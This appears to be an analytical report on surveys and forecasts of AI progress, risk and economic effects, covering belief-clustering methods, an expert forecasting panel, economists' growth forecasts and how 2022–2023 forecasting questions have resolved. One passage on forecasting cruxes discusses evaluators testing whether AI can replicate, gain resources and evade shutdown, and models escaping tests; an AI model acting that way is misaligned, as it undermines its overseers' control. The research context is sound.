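The question about worries is also weak evidence of how probable respondents thought a catastrophe was. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the survey suggests that they are not, and only 3% of respondents put existential risk first. But someone who gives extinction a 5% chance, like the median respondent in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, could easily be more worried about misinformation, and their answer to the UCL question would then make them look unconcerned about extinction.

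Neither survey links individual respondents' views on scaling to when they expect AGI or to their views on risk. O'Donovan and colleagues report nothing about scaling, and people who believe AGI is inevitable may not expect it soon.

### Why an algorithm finds two camps

Field's diagram appears to show two camps, and the first report on the UCL survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), also compares "optimist" and "pessimist" researchers. Such patterns can appear even in populations without separate camps.

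Analyses usually start with a correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between each pair of questions. It shows how the answers are related, but not how the people are distributed. Suppose that everyone has a position on a single scale from "AI is a tool" to "AI is an agent", and that most people are near the middle. If each statement has a correlation of 0.6 with that position, and the rest of each answer is unrelated noise, then any two "tool" statements will have a correlation of 0.36, as will any two "agent" statements. A diagram like Field's, which draws a line between two statements if their correlation is at least 0.25, would show two tight groups of beliefs even though nearly everyone had moderate views.

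Principal component analysis starts from a similar table and finds the weighted combination of answers that varies most from person to person. If k questions all have the same positive correlation r with one another, and their answers are equally spread out, the first combination accounts for this share of the total variation:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

If every pair of five questions has a correlation of 0.3, the best single weighted combination of the answers accounts for 44% of their variation, compared with 20% if the questions were unrelated. A high share means one dimension summarises the answers well, but people may still be spread smoothly along it rather than falling into separate groups. Michael and colleagues used 101 features, including demographic ones. Their first combination accounted for 11.7% of the variation, and they needed 34 to account for 80%. You could therefore infer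 little about most of a researcher's other opinions from their view of large models.

A clustering algorithm does sort people. One common method, k-means, works as follows when an analyst asks for two groups:

1. Choose two starting points among the possible sets of answers.
2. Assign each person to the nearer point.
3. Move each point to the average of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nobody changes group.

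The algorithm searches for the division that puts people's answers as close as possible to their group's average. It does not test whether people form two groups, so it will return two from any data in which their answers differ.

K-means can produce two clusters that look convincing even when concern about AI follows a single bell curve. With enough data, it will split the curve roughly down the middle. The averages of the two halves will be about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the split will account for about 64% of the variance in concern. But two people just either side of the split will be almost equally concerned.

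Comparing the halves on another belief doesn't show that the camps are real, because a correlation between the two beliefs is enough to make the halves differ. If expected dates for AGI have a correlation of 0.3 with concern, the average dates in the two halves will differ by nearly half a standard deviation. With 300 respondents, that difference would be highly significant in a standard test, even if there were no camps.

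An analyst can check whether groups are real by running the same algorithm on simulated answers that have the same correlations but no groups, and seeing whether the real data divide more cleanly. They can also cluster random halves of the sample separately to see whether the same groups appear. Plotting the answers to look for a gap in the middle can help too, but it can miss real groups. Two equally large groups, each following a bell curve with the same spread, produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

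Latent profile analysis, a more flexible method, treats the population as a mixture of several types and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each. Analysts usually try different numbers of types and penalise models with more types for their added complexity. Even so, the method can produce several types from a single lopsided spread of opinion.

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), as summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, used this method on 2,352 AI scientists' views of risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, saw both as high. Another 28.8% had "ambiguous" views, 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were sceptical. The largest group is hard to place in either of the usual camps and resembles the worried optimists in the AI Impacts survey.

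Oxford University Press' *AI attitudes and behaviour* reports a cluster analysis that sorted more than 2,000 researchers into eight groups, ranging from "Challengers", who fundamentally oppose AI, to "Pioneers". The survey was about using AI in research, so its eight groups do not contradict Field's two views. The number of groups in any such study also depends partly on the questions and the method, so it is not a count of the camps in the field.

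### Which links have researchers measured?

The table lists the links that these surveys measured, followed by two that they did not.

| Pair of beliefs | Published result |
|---|---|
| Scaling is enough / AI is progressing towards AGI | Correlation no stronger than 0.28 (Michael and colleagues) |
| Scaling is enough / AI catastrophe is plausible | No stronger than 0.28, in either direction (Michael and colleagues) |
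| AI is progressing towards AGI / AI catastrophe is plausible | Positive (Michael and colleagues) |
| AI could transform the economy / AI catastrophe is plausible | Positive (Michael and colleagues) |
| AGI is inevitable / existential risk or alignment is the main worry | 5% of believers, 1% of non-believers (O’Donovan and colleagues) |
| When we should build AGI / how serious the risk is | Worried people want it later (Field) |
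| When AGI will arrive / scaling is enough | Apparently none |
| When AGI will arrive / how likely a catastrophe is | Apparently none from surveys of AI researchers |

The popular account of the two camps depends heavily on the last two rows. In this account, people who trust scaling expect AGI early, and people who expect AGI early fear it more. Both claims are plausible, and the 2022 tournament offers some support for the second, because its most worried participants also made extreme long-run forecasts. Among AI researchers more widely, though, both claims are still assumptions.

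Even the measured links are mostly between survey answers that only roughly capture the beliefs that matter. Calling a catastrophe "plausible" could mean giving it a 1% chance or a 40% chance, and two people who both see progress towards AGI could have timelines that differ by 50 years. The figures for scaling also come from 2022, when respondents were judging models that are now long out of date. The two beliefs were only loosely connected then, but researchers who have since seen models improve may connect them differently.

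## Expert panels and economists: capability forecasts and economic forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly covered what AI will be able to do and how bad the consequences might be. They cover economic growth, jobs and the everyday use of AI much less, although people often assume that economists and the AI industry disagree most about these topics. Two recent projects from the Forecasting Research Institute cover both kinds of question. One is a monthly survey of the same panel. In the other, researchers asked economists and others how the US economy would change if AI reached a specified level of ability by 2030.

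### The monthly panel

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey its members every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first three surveys. The researchers recruited people policymakers would be likely to consult about AI, and 339 of these experts completed at least one survey: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

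Each survey has five or six questions. The first survey covered AI progress in general, the second covered science, and the third covered adoption and social effects. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Every question comes with rules for deciding the answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute awards prizes for accuracy. The institute first repeated a question in the eighth survey, which also covered AGI dates, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

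### How much does a profession tell you?

Murphy and colleagues looked at 68 forecasts where it was clear whether a higher or lower figure meant more AI progress. They compared every pair of the four expert groups on each forecast, making 408 comparisons. Only 32 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, and about 20 would be expected by chance if the groups held identical views. The economists were not consistently more doubtful than people working in the AI industry.

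These tests could easily have missed modest differences between professions. With 70 people in each of two groups, a standard test will miss a real difference of a third of a standard deviation about half the time. But the tests would probably have detected a large, general split between economists and engineers.

Superforecasters and the public differed more from the experts. Superforecasters expected significantly less progress than experts in 26% of the forecasts and more in 4%. The public expected less in 71% and more in 21%. Even so, people within each group disagreed with one another by more than the groups did. Self-driving cars produced one of the larger gaps between experts and superforecasters:

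| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | Median | Middle half of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 3% to 25% |
| Public | 12% | 5% to 29% |

The expert and superforecaster medians are 12 points apart, but the middle half of the experts' forecasts spans 30 points. If you picked one expert and one superforecaster at random, the expert would give the higher figure about 68% of the time, ignoring ties. Across all 68 forecasts, the expert would expect faster progress than the superforecaster only about 55% of the time, and faster progress than a random member of the public about 58% of the time.

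A person's profession is therefore a poor predictor of their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and have the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

Many panel members were also unsure of their own forecasts, which makes them hard to class as optimists or pessimists. The median expert's central forecast was that generative AI will assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, and the middle half of central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. Murphy and colleagues also asked each expert for a low figure, with a 25% chance that the true share would be below it, and a high figure, with a 25% chance that it would be above. The median answers were 9% and 28%, so a typical expert's own range was about as wide as the middle half of the experts' central forecasts. Across all the questions of this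 kind, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other 51%.

### Do people who expect fast progress also expect large effects?

At the group level, high forecasts on one question do not reliably go with high forecasts on others. Superforecasters expected fewer self-driving taxis than experts did and expected AI to use less electricity, but they forecast that drugs discovered with AI would make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. The public expected AI to assist 10% of work hours by 2030, compared with the experts' 18%, yet gave slightly more weight to a scenario of rapid AI progress.

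For that last comparison, Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23% among experts and 26% among the public. The researchers first reported these figures as probabilities, but someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute reworded the finding after criticism of this kind.

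None of the panel's five headline findings addresses whether the individuals who expect the fastest progress also expect the largest effects. The closest published evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts working in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and they paid the economists and AI experts $100 an hour.

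Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can cut years of research to months or days.

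AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The researchers told respondents that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties might delay AI's use.

Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%. They then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, economic growth was one of the things participants had to suppose, but here they supposed a level of AI and forecast the growth. These are the economists' median forecasts for 2030:

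| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| US electricity used by AI | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

Economists' forecasts of how much people would use AI depended heavily on the scenario. The work and electricity figures were both about three times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Forecast growth rose by 1.3 percentage points, which is a lot for an economy that usually grows by 2% or 3% a year, but far less than some people in the AI industry predict.

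Karger and colleagues also split respondents by whether they gave the rapid scenario an above-median or below-median probability. Economists in the upper half tended to forecast slightly higher growth and slightly fewer people working or looking for work. But the two halves' forecasts overlapped a great deal, so the probability an economist gives to rapid progress only weakly predicts their growth forecast.

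This is partly arithmetic. The middle half of economists put the probability of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. If two economists at opposite ends of that range both expected 3.3% growth with rapid progress and 2.4% without it, their overall growth forecasts would differ by only 0.12 percentage points. Ordinary disagreement about the economy could easily hide a difference that small.

In February 2026, LEAP members gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than respondents in the economic study did, but Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts.

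### Two economists with the same timeline

Three invented economists show why it helps to ask for forecasts under each scenario.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Emil | 20% | 7% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Farah | 80% | 3% | 2% | 2.8% |

Like Ada and Cara, Dora and Emil agree about how likely rapid progress is but not about what it would do. If rapid progress happens, the gap between their forecasts will grow from 0.8 points to 4. Dora and Farah, like Ada and Ben, will agree completely once they find out whether it happens.

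Karger and colleagues applied the same idea to the whole sample. They combined the economists' forecasts into one distribution, and divided its variance (a measure of spread) in two:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

They then divided each part again, into individuals' own uncertainty and disagreement between individuals. This example ignores any uncertainty Dora and Emil have about growth within a scenario. Their forecasts differ only if progress is rapid, when Dora's 3% and Emil's 7% have a variance of 4. Rapid progress has a 20% chance of happening, so this contributes 0.8. Their average forecasts are 5% with rapid progress and 2% without it, which adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 3² = 1.44. This second term comes entirely from their shared uncertainty about which scenario will happen. All their disagreement is in the first term, 0.8, and is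 about economics.

The real economists' answers divided as follows. "Participation" is the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

| Share of total variance | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
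| Participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance came from individual economists' own uncertainty. They disagreed with each other almost entirely about how a given level of AI would affect the economy. For growth in 2030, this question accounted for 16.1 of the 16.4 percentage points of disagreement, or 98%.

The economists' other answers make this less surprising. An economist with the median views who became certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast for 2025–29 from 2.5% to 3.3%, a change of 0.8 percentage points. When all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points, twice the size of that change.

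### Disagreement about AI that the division misses

Karger and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree about the AI, not the economics. The challenge is serious, but the 98% figure probably overstates the role of economics, for three reasons.

The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for full ranges only for rapid progress and for the overall forecast. So if one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the method counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. The middle half of the economists gave slow progress a probability between 16.8% and 60%, but growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. A rough calculation suggests that correcting for this would raise the share of the 2030 variance attributed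 to disagreement about capabilities from 0.3% to about 2%, leaving most of the disagreement about economics.

The second problem mainly affects the forecasts for 2050. Within a scenario, everyone assumed the same AI capabilities in 2030, so the spread can't come from different timelines up to that year, but it can come from different views about the following 20 years. For example, two economists might both assume slow progress until 2030, but only one might expect a breakthrough in 2035. Their difference would appear in the table as disagreement within a scenario, which may help explain why such disagreement is so large for participation in 2050.

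Respondents could also imagine different machines within the rapid scenario, which combines research, programming and robotics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it added little disagreement, because respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. If many people pictured AI without capable robots, however, the median growth forecast is for a weaker technology than the one in the scenario.

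Cunningham could also be right about a different group of people. Most of these economists thought rapid progress unlikely, so they disagreed little about how likely it was. A typical economist would disagree much more with the head of an AI company who is almost certain of superhuman AI by 2030. Karger and colleagues say that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations.

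### Supposing the same AI moved the groups apart

The economists and AI experts disagreed more about growth when they supposed rapid progress than they did overall.

| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2045–49, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual growth, 2045–49, supposing rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
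| Participation, 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation, 2050, supposing rapid progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The gap between economists' and AI experts' growth forecasts rose from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Agreement about when powerful AI would arrive would not have closed this gap, just as it would not have closed the gap on extinction in the 2022 tournament.

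AI experts expected a larger share of people to be working or looking for work in 2050 than economists did, but a slightly smaller share than economists did if AI progress was rapid. In that case they also expected higher unemployment, with a median forecast of 8% in 2050 compared with the economists' 6%. Many AI experts seem to have expected rapid progress to bring high growth without plentiful jobs, so optimism about growth does not always go with optimism about employment.

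### Why growth might stay modest, or might not

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to have much effect on measured productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration. Some thought rapid progress could reduce growth if many people left work or society became unstable.

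A LEAP expert similarly argued that when AI speeds up most of an industry, the steps it cannot speed up limit how fast the whole industry can go. The expert compared these bottlenecks to the Suez Canal, where a blockage would cost far more than it does now if world trade grew enormously. The economy may have thousands of these bottlenecks, and nobody will notice many of them until everything around them gets faster.

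Respondents who expected larger effects thought AI could automate a wider range of work, raise productivity and shorten the time between inventions. On the LEAP panel, many of those who expected rapid progress thought AI would help improve AI. Others thought AI differed from earlier technologies because it adds to human intelligence and may eventually exceed it. If so, electricity and cars are a poor guide to how fast AI will change the economy.

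Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, when AI would have had two decades to spread. Yet under rapid progress, the economists' median growth forecast rose only from 3.3% for the late 2020s to 3.5% for the late 2040s, while the AI experts' rose from 3.7% to 5.3%. The economists must therefore have had another reason to expect modest growth, such as permanent bottlenecks, unless they stayed too close to the historical figures that the survey displayed prominently, a possibility that Karger and colleagues raise themselves.

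Whether these forecasts are modest depends on the comparison. The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% annual growth for 2025–29 was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts to which the researchers compared it. If growth rose to the 3.5% they expected with rapid progress, the economy would be about 25% larger by 2050 than if it stayed at 2.5%. The economists were also uncertain about growth under rapid progress. The median economist gave a 10% chance that it would exceed 7% a year in the late 2040s and a 10% chance that it would be below 1%. The median AI expert gave a 10% chance that it would exceed 9.3%. No group's median forecast came close to the 30% annual growth discussed in some of the literature on explosive growth.

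### Who answered, and who stayed

Both projects had low response rates. About 7% of the people on LEAP's expert recruitment lists took part. In the economic study, the researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) completed the survey, and then removed 26 of the 147 for not meeting their criteria. Only two of the 69 economists came from the "well-known" group, which included Nobel laureates. An eight-hour survey probably appeals most to people already interested in the subject.

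On the LEAP panel, 28% of experts had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the main results hardly changed. But reweighting works only if the laboratory staff who replied think like those who did not. If the laboratory staff with the shortest timelines were too busy to take part, giving their colleagues' answers more weight would not replace the missing views.

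The number of experts completing the survey also fell, by 23% between the first and second rounds and by 4% between the second and third. The early surveys covered different subjects, so comparing members' views on AI progress with their views on adoption means leaving out those who missed a round.

The breakdown of the economists' disagreement also omits between 11% and 21% of their forecasts, depending on the question, because the researchers could not fit full distributions to them. Some of the economists who gave these forecasts may have contradicted themselves, but others may have had consistent views that the researchers' curves could not represent.

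## What happened to the disagreements as forecasts came due

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but some of the shorter-term forecasts the same people made in 2022 and 2023 can now be checked. The results show who was surprised and by how much, and in a few cases whether the surprise was one that people had said would change their minds.

### Who underestimated AI progress?

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

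| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the AI experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Olympiad result surprised them most. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, three years after the tournament. The median superforecaster had expected this to take 13 years, and the median AI expert eight.

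One way to weigh these figures is to treat the two groups' forecasts as rival theories. The experts gave the Olympiad result about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had thought the two theories equally likely to be right should have moved to about 79% in favour of the experts'. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives a factor of about 65, but that is valid only if the results were independent. The same improvements in language models probably produced all four, so the combined evidence is much closer in strength to a single result.

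The evidence is also about how fast AI improves, which was never the main disagreement about extinction. The superforecasters could therefore admit they had been badly wrong about the Olympiad and still give nearly the same forecast of extinction.

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had also forecast faster progress than superforecasters on AI, but there they were more accurate. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect fast progress, and this helped the experts on AI because AI did advance quickly.

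Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend-extending rule.

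This gives some support to the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. That observation was a good guide to most of these questions, but it must have been a bad guide to the AI benchmarks, and both sides would probably agree that AI is the subject where they need to know whether it holds.

### Were the more accurate forecasters less worried?

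The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their forecasts of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Track records can't easily settle the disagreement about AI risk, because the more accurate participants in the tournament were not noticeably more or less worried than the others. People sometimes trust the lower risk estimates because superforecasters have a history of accuracy, and this finding weakens that argument. It also means that the experts' better record on AI benchmarks doesn't show that accurate forecasters share their fears.

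With a correlation near zero, this test does not distinguish between the two sides, but one may still be more likely to be right about 2100. The test also does not show whether beliefs about AI progress are related to beliefs about risk, because the institute compared risk forecasts with accuracy rather than with how much progress people expected.

The test could also have missed a real but modest relationship. Each participant answered only some of the shorter-run questions, so luck had a large effect on their score. Suppose that accurate forecasters are less worried, with a true correlation of −0.3, and that the reliabilities are 0.3 for accuracy and 0.7 for views on risk. The observed correlation would then be about −0.14, which would reach statistical significance less than half of the time even with all 169 participants. These reliabilities are invented, but real ones could easily be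 as low.

Mixing subjects could also hide a relationship. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would have gained points on AI but lost them on hydrogen and carbon capture, ending with an ordinary score. A correlation between AI risk forecasts and accuracy on AI questions alone would be more informative, although it would rest on only a few questions.

### How the 2023 questions stand

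Participants in the adversarial collaboration forecast a list of possible cruxes, nearly all with deadlines around 2030. The table gives each group's median probability for six of them. By autumn 2026, about half the time to those deadlines had passed, so "not met" means only that a crux had not been met by then.

| Question, shortened | Skeptics | Concerned | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 20% | 10% | Met |
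| AI reliably writes long programs without bugs | 70% | 65% | Unclear |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | Unclear |
| The computing power needed for top performance falls 100-fold in a month | 2% | 15% | Unclear |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 10% | 80% | Not met |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 3% | 5% | Not met |

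**Mathematics.** Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether AI would be responsible for solving one of the "unsolved Hilbert's problems", one of the "unsolved Millennium Prize problems" or the Collatz conjecture. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each Millennium Prize problem since 2000.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal AI system. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 AI agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. It came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

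A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thought the code reflected a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. This matters little for the 2023 question, since one correct proof is enough.

On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is on both Hilbert's and the Clay institute's lists of major unsolved problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several checking programs the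 next day. Mathematicians are also studying a rival 900-page draft written without AI.

OpenAI's third candidate would not count because it covers only the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which is about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. A committee of five physicists accepted the OpenAI model's proof of that half in November, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the second half remains open.

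The question's conditions have therefore been met in substance, but its rules leave the formal decision to a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, who would have to agree that "key pieces of a solution were identified using prompts to an AI system". The Navier–Stokes proof seems to pass that test easily. Whether the Riemann proof passes may depend on how much of the main idea came from Claude.

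The skeptics had given this outcome twice the probability that the concerned participants had, whereas in the tournament the experts were both more worried and less surprised by the Olympiad result. The groups were small and most people spent no more than ten minutes on the question, so this does not show that skeptics understand mathematical AI better. Still, it counts against the assumption that the less worried camp always expects less from the technology.

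The question was whether an AI would "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" before 2030. Lean proofs make this hard to answer. An AI wrote the Yang–Mills formalisation, which is about a million lines of code, and its logic passes a mechanical check. But a proof isn't a program that people use, and a bug usually means that a program does something its users did not want. The Navier–Stokes code also passed its check, but it did not match the paper that came with it. A few successes by unreleased systems also do not show that AI can do this reliably.

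The **autonomous replication** question resolves only if ARC Evals (now METR), or an evaluator with similar aims, concludes that leading models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. The evidence must come from the real world or a close simulation. A model that escapes from a test, or copies itself after a researcher has removed the obstacles, has shown only part of what the question requires. If evaluators disagree, a panel must determine what most of them believe. Dangerous behaviour could therefore become quite common before the question resolves.

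The efficiency question requires the computing power needed for "state-of-the-art performance" on the most widely used test in some major field of AI, such as language, to fall 100-fold within a month. One concerned participant in 2023 put the normal rate of improvement at tenfold every two years, so a 100-fold fall would normally take four years. Outsiders would also find the result hard to check, because companies often keep their computing budgets secret and the most popular benchmark keeps changing.

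The fifth question was whether "the US government implements regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". As of early October 2026, there was no general federal rule of this kind. The wording is loose enough that existing rules on medical devices containing AI could arguably count, and different readings may explain part of the large gap between the 10% and 80% forecasts. The skeptics look better so far, but the concerned participants still have time to be proved right. A forecaster who gave 80% in 2023, and thought such a rule equally likely to arrive in any month, would now still give it about 55%.

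The last question required "enforced international agreements to stop/pause further AI capabilities research and development", lasting at least six months. A company suspending its own training for any length of time would not count. Both groups thought such an agreement unlikely, so its absence is almost no evidence of which group forecasts better.

### Did participants expect these events to change their minds?

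Participants expected the one event that has clearly happened, AI solving one of the mathematical problems, to matter very little. The median skeptic gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe if AI solved one and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's medians were 20% and 23.75%, so a solution, if anything, slightly lowered their estimate of the risk. The median skeptic's estimate was 0.12% whether or not AI could write bug-free code.

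If researchers questioned the same 22 people today and found their forecasts of catastrophe unchanged, that would therefore be weak evidence of stubbornness, because the participants had said they would respond this way. The events they expected to change their forecasts more have not clearly happened. A positive finding on autonomous replication would have raised the median skeptic's forecast from about 0.1% to 1%, and an enforced pause would have lowered the median concerned participant's forecast to 9%.

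Some people have reacted much more strongly to the mathematics than the 2023 forecasts suggested. Understanding AI reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The hypothesis has special significance in this debate because of a thought experiment in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove it turns the solar system into computing hardware. However, Understanding AI also raises the possibility that the ability to solve such problems does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

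A skeptic could add that the proof arrived without the catastrophe in Bostrom's example. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the example was about what a powerful system might do in pursuit of a harmless goal, not about how hard the hypothesis would be to prove. The alarmed reading also has a gap. A proof shows that AI can reason better than expected about a precisely stated problem, but that doesn't directly answer the questions that mainly divided the two groups in 2023: what goals AI would have, how quickly it would gain power and how people would respond.

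Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that mathematicians disagree about the value of a proof that a computer has checked but no person has read in full. It adds that no outsider had yet checked a second, stronger Navier–Stokes result, which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced in November.

### Have the people themselves changed their minds?

Participants expected to learn most before 2030 from changes of mind among people they already trusted. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament, surveyed again in 2030, would give at least a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The median skeptic put the probability of this at 5%, and the median concerned participant put it at 30%. For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers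 (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that their own estimate had halved. The median concerned participant put the probability of this at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 3%.

Both questions remain open. The first cannot be resolved before the 2030 survey. The tournament's existing data can't replace that survey because participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, as the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes. The institute's 2025 analysis of accuracy and risk therefore compared new accuracy scores with opinions recorded by that date.

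The thresholds would also miss a good deal of movement. Superforecasters started at a median of 0.38%, which would have to rise about 13-fold to reach 5%. If it rose to 3%, the AI experts' figure from 2022, the original gap would have closed, but the question would still resolve as "no". The question about alignment researchers counts only those who become less worried, not those who become more worried.

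### Timelines in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence on timelines comes from different people answering different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave its AGI forecasts in a June 2026 report. The definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

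The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so a median date of 2050 among the cases where it arrives implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave a 46% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. The two figures are close despite four years of startling progress, but they cannot show whether anyone changed their view, because the panel's experts include economists and policy specialists, and its definition of AGI may be harder to meet than Bostrom's judgement.

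The order of the groups also reversed. In 2022, the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the AI experts did, but in 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than its experts. The superforecasters may have caught up because they had been more surprised by AI progress. The reversal could equally reflect the new definition, the wider range of experts, or the exclusion of cases in which AGI does not arrive this century.

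Other forecasts moved in opposite directions. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group known for its short timelines, moved its forecasts for milestones in automating AI development, such as AI taking over all the coding at a leading AI company, to earlier dates. On Metaculus, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. That question requires a single system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a language-understanding test and the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play.

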